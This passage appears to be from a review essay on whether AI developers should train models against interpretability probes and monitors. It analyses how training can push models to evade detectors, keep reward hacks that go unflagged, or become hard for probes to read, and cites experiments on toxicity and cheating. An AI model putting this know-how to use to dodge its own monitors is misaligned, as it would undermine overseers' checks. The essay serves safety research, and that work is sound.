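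With the saved detector, the odds are 1 × (1/0.1) = 10. With the detector used in training, they are 9 × (1/0.9) = 10. Training on a detector improves the first factor and worsens the second, so it can raise or lower the final odds. If training made the detector useless, the training would have to fix at least 82% of the bad models to match the odds with the saved detector.

Although the percentages are equal, the developers learn much more with the saved detector. They find nine in ten of the bad models, so they know that about half their attempts go wrong and have 45 failures to study. If they use the detector in training, they find only one bad model in ten, and 99 passes out of 100 look like a great success.

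They would see the same 99 passes if training had fixed nothing and the detector now caught only 2% of the 50 bad models. A passing model would then be good with probability 50/99, or about 51%. They can't tell from the detector's results whether this happened or training worked. They can therefore calculate the 91% figure only if they know how many models training fixed and how far the catch rate fell, and measuring either requires a check that training has not damaged.

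If the developers save the detector for testing, however, they must train about 1.8 models for each one that passes, compared with 1.01 if they train on the detector. In the reply to MacDermott, each hypothetical run costs $10 billion, and few companies would discard several models at that price. A company that can afford only one run has a 50% chance of a good model if it saves the detector for testing and a 90% chance if it trains on the detector.

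The calculation also treats the candidates as independent, but the same people train them in similar ways, so if one fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Developers who change their methods after each failure are also indirectly using the check to steer training, which may remove the problems it detects and leave the others. In the paper that prompted Mowshowitz's post, OpenAI researchers raised this concern about repairing training tasks that a monitor had flagged, but they had found no evidence of the effect.

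How much developers lose also depends on how good the check was before training. If a detector not used in training catches only 20% of bad models, a passing model is good with probability 50/90, or about 56%, little better than the initial 50%. Nanda thinks interpretability is still in roughly this position. He regards its use in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports published with its models, as experimental, and doubts that any important conclusion depends on it. That makes experiments with such training less risky now, but the critics mainly worry about losing better tools that do not exist yet.

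### Frozen and retrained probes

Nanda is less worried about training against a frozen probe than about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so. If a model learns to avoid triggering a frozen probe, developers may still be able to train a new one afterwards. Regular retraining would probably make the method more effective, but it also pushes the model to become hard for any probe to read. A commenter disagreed, arguing that if new probes have kept up with the model so far, they will probably keep doing so.

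Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, measured how well new probes detect toxicity after training. They used a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that had not been trained to avoid toxic answers. For each of 10,000 prompts, the model wrote five answers, and training taught it to prefer the least toxic to the most toxic. The toxicity scores came from either an ordinary text classifier, one probe or ten probes. They then tested the probes used in training, others they had held out, and new ones trained on the finished model. The table gives each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a toxic answer above a harmless one.

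| Source of the scores | Toxic answers | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic answers 23% of the time. Training on the probes reduced that rate and left all the probes accurate. Surprisingly, training on the text classifier reduced the probes' accuracy more. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to tell answers apart by their probe scores favors keeping the features that the probes detect.

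They also tried adding a probe's score to the loss and backpropagating through it while the model learned from toxic comments. New probes still had an AUC of at least 0.957. But the penalty reduced toxic answers only from 38% to 35%, a difference of three answers on the 100 test prompts, which could easily be chance. Since the training barely changed the model's behaviour, we can infer little from this result about how stronger training would affect the reading.

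Each result comes from one run, and Wehner and Fritz describe them as noisy. They did not retrain probes during training, which is the practice that worries Nanda most. His preference for frozen probes would lose its main support if new probes worked equally well whether the model had been trained against frozen probes or retrained ones. In one set of experiments described in the Aether review, periodically retraining the probes made little difference to how honest the models became, which casts doubt on Nanda's guess that retraining would be more effective.

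Toxicity is also an easy case, because researchers can label the trained model's answers with a text classifier and use those labels to build a new probe. To retrain a lie detector, they would need examples in which they knew the trained model was lying. If they could reliably recognise such lies from the text, they would have less need for the detector.

Other proposals concern when to train on a reading. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* suggests doing it once, at the end, because alternating it with ordinary training would repeatedly create bad behaviours and keep the ones that escape detection. The reply to MacDermott suggests there is a case for training on the reading early, while the model is too weak to get around the test and its values are still forming. Neither gives experimental evidence for the timing it proposes.

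### Rewards without gradients

Using a probe's score only as a reward avoids the direct pressure that backpropagating through the probe puts on the activations. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) argues that this can reduce bad behaviour much faster than it damages the probe's reading. Suppose an accurate probe flags 16 of a model's 32 attempts as cheating. Nearly all of the other 16 passed because the model didn't cheat, so training mostly reinforces honest attempts.

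*No, detached linear probes won't save us* (2026) replies that reinforcement learning is very good at finding rare successes. If one attempt in 10,000 were a cheat that the probe missed, a run with 9.8 million graded attempts, like Prasad and colleagues', would contain about 980 such cheats.

Training favours these cheats only if they get more reward than honest attempts. Suppose they do, and each update raises the ratio of cheats to honest attempts by 10%. Cheats that start as one in 10,000 attempts would be as common as honest ones after about 97 updates, because 1.1⁹⁷ is roughly 10,000. In this simple model, a very accurate probe delays the problem but doesn't prevent it.

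Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, proposes a stronger separation, based on his account of the brain. One part of the system would hold beliefs and another desires. The probe would read the beliefs, but the reward would change only the desires, so no gradient would directly alter what the probe reads. Byrnes later added a correction that if the system happened to misbehave without triggering the probe, the reward could still make it repeat that behavior. Language models also lack this division between beliefs and desires.

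The evidence for rewards is encouraging but limited. Prasad and colleagues' probes could still rank the trained model's attempts, and McGrath says this approach has kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. But *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found a trade-off in coding tasks. Detectors that gave the model more information during training suppressed cheating, but models evaded them more often.

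The critics also argue that the experiments have been too short. Someone could test this by continuing such a run for much longer and tracking the behaviour with an independent measure. If the behaviour returned while the probe's readings stayed good, that would refute the case for rewards, because using the probe only as a reward would only have delayed the behaviour.

### Making the acceptable solution easier

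Training puts less pressure on a reading when the model has an easy and acceptable way to do well. This is the idea behind McGrath's principle of "not fighting backprop". If the model can do well only by defeating the reading, the reading must withstand the full pressure of training.

Suppose an honest attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q and earns 1 if it does. A cheat also earns 1, unless the detector catches it, which happens with probability c. Honesty then pays better on average if

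q > 1 − c.

With c = 0.9, the model only has to solve more than 10% of problems honestly. If training lowers c to 0.5, it has to solve more than half. A detector of the same quality can therefore work on easy problems and fail on hard ones.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* supports this, since adding easier coding problems to the training could reduce cheating. The same idea also helps explain the results on hallucination. A model that doesn't know a fact can always say so, and the Aether review suggests this is why Prasad and colleagues' probes kept working.

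Less cheating does not prove that the detector stayed accurate, however. Researchers could test the principle by varying only the difficulty of the honest solution and checking the detector against independent labels after training. If the detector lost as much accuracy when the honest solution was easy as when it was hard, the principle would not protect the check. Even if the principle works, developers may not be able to rely on it for the most capable models, because they want those models to solve problems that have no easy solution.

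### One set of tools for training and another for testing

To preserve a held-out check, McGrath proposes using different interpretability tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little enough compute to run constantly, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. A final test happens once, so it can use slow tools that take much more compute, such as language models that describe activations (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbaliser is one) or AI agents that investigate a model for a long time.

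Whether a second tool still works as a check after training depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the tool used in training. Suppose a probe catches 90 of 100 bad models, and training on it leaves only the 10 it misses. A second tool that also caught 90% of the original models will catch about 9 of those 10 if its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, but none if it misses the same models, even though its catch rate before training was the same in both cases.

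McGrath recognises this limit, pointing out that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so they could all miss a representation that breaks it. He therefore puts more hope in language models that interpret activations, because these can recognise a wider range of patterns. The Aether review likewise says that developers should keep some measures unrelated to the ones they train on, and that researchers don't yet know how closely different measures are related.

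Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes are only a weak test. They were fitted to different examples from the probes used to train the model and pointed in quite different directions, but both sets were linear probes on the same layer, fitted to labels from the same classifier. Nanda says he doesn't know whether training against a probe would also damage tools that answer questions about activations.

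An experiment could train against one tool, then measure how often the bad behaviour still occurs and how often each of the other tools catches it. If training on a low-compute probe made the compute-intensive tools as inaccurate as the probe itself, dividing the tools between training and checking would fail. If those tools remained accurate on behaviour that the probe no longer detected, McGrath would have the kind of solution he says a frontier run requires.

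### Whether internals deserve a stricter rule

Nanda calls the ban on using internals in training an "isolated demand for rigor", a standard applied to one method but not to similar ones. All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model rates answers against written principles and training raises the ratings. Those ratings can be wrong, and training can produce answers that only look good to the model rating them, yet few people would ban the method. The essay takes current models' fairly good behaviour as evidence that training on such stand-ins can work, and recommends using some in training and keeping others for evaluation.

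Some critics are consistent. The same essay notes that the alignment researcher John Wentworth also objects to training on judgements of outputs. Others have a reason to treat internals differently, because outputs, written reasoning and internals come in a causal order. Developers who train on outputs can still check the written reasoning and the internals, but they lose the last of these checks if they train on internals. This reason is weaker if, as Nanda maintains, "internals" covers many tools that fail in different ways.

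Companies already have a stricter rule for written reasoning. In a January 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that developers avoid training written reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal. The accidental penalty in Google's work on Gemini 4 Argon is part of the evidence for that rule. Nanda argues that nobody could have known beforehand that written reasoning would respond to training so differently from final answers, so people shouldn't assume that internals will behave like either.

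Wehner and Fritz's result somewhat supports his argument, because training on the text classifier damaged the probes more than training on the probes did. The Aether review also reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can make existing probes less accurate even when the probes aren't used in training. A developer who never trains on internals may therefore still lose an internal check, and should test it after training.

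To compare the two methods fairly, researchers could train some models on outputs and others on internal readings until an independent measure showed the same improvement in behaviour, then test how well the remaining checks worked. If training on internal readings damaged those checks much more, the stricter rule would be justified and Nanda's charge would fail. Until someone does this on large models, the answer to the critics' point about burden of proof depends on the stakes. Researchers can reasonably train small models on internal readings to learn what happens, but a company that wants to do so in a frontier run should first show that it still has a working check.
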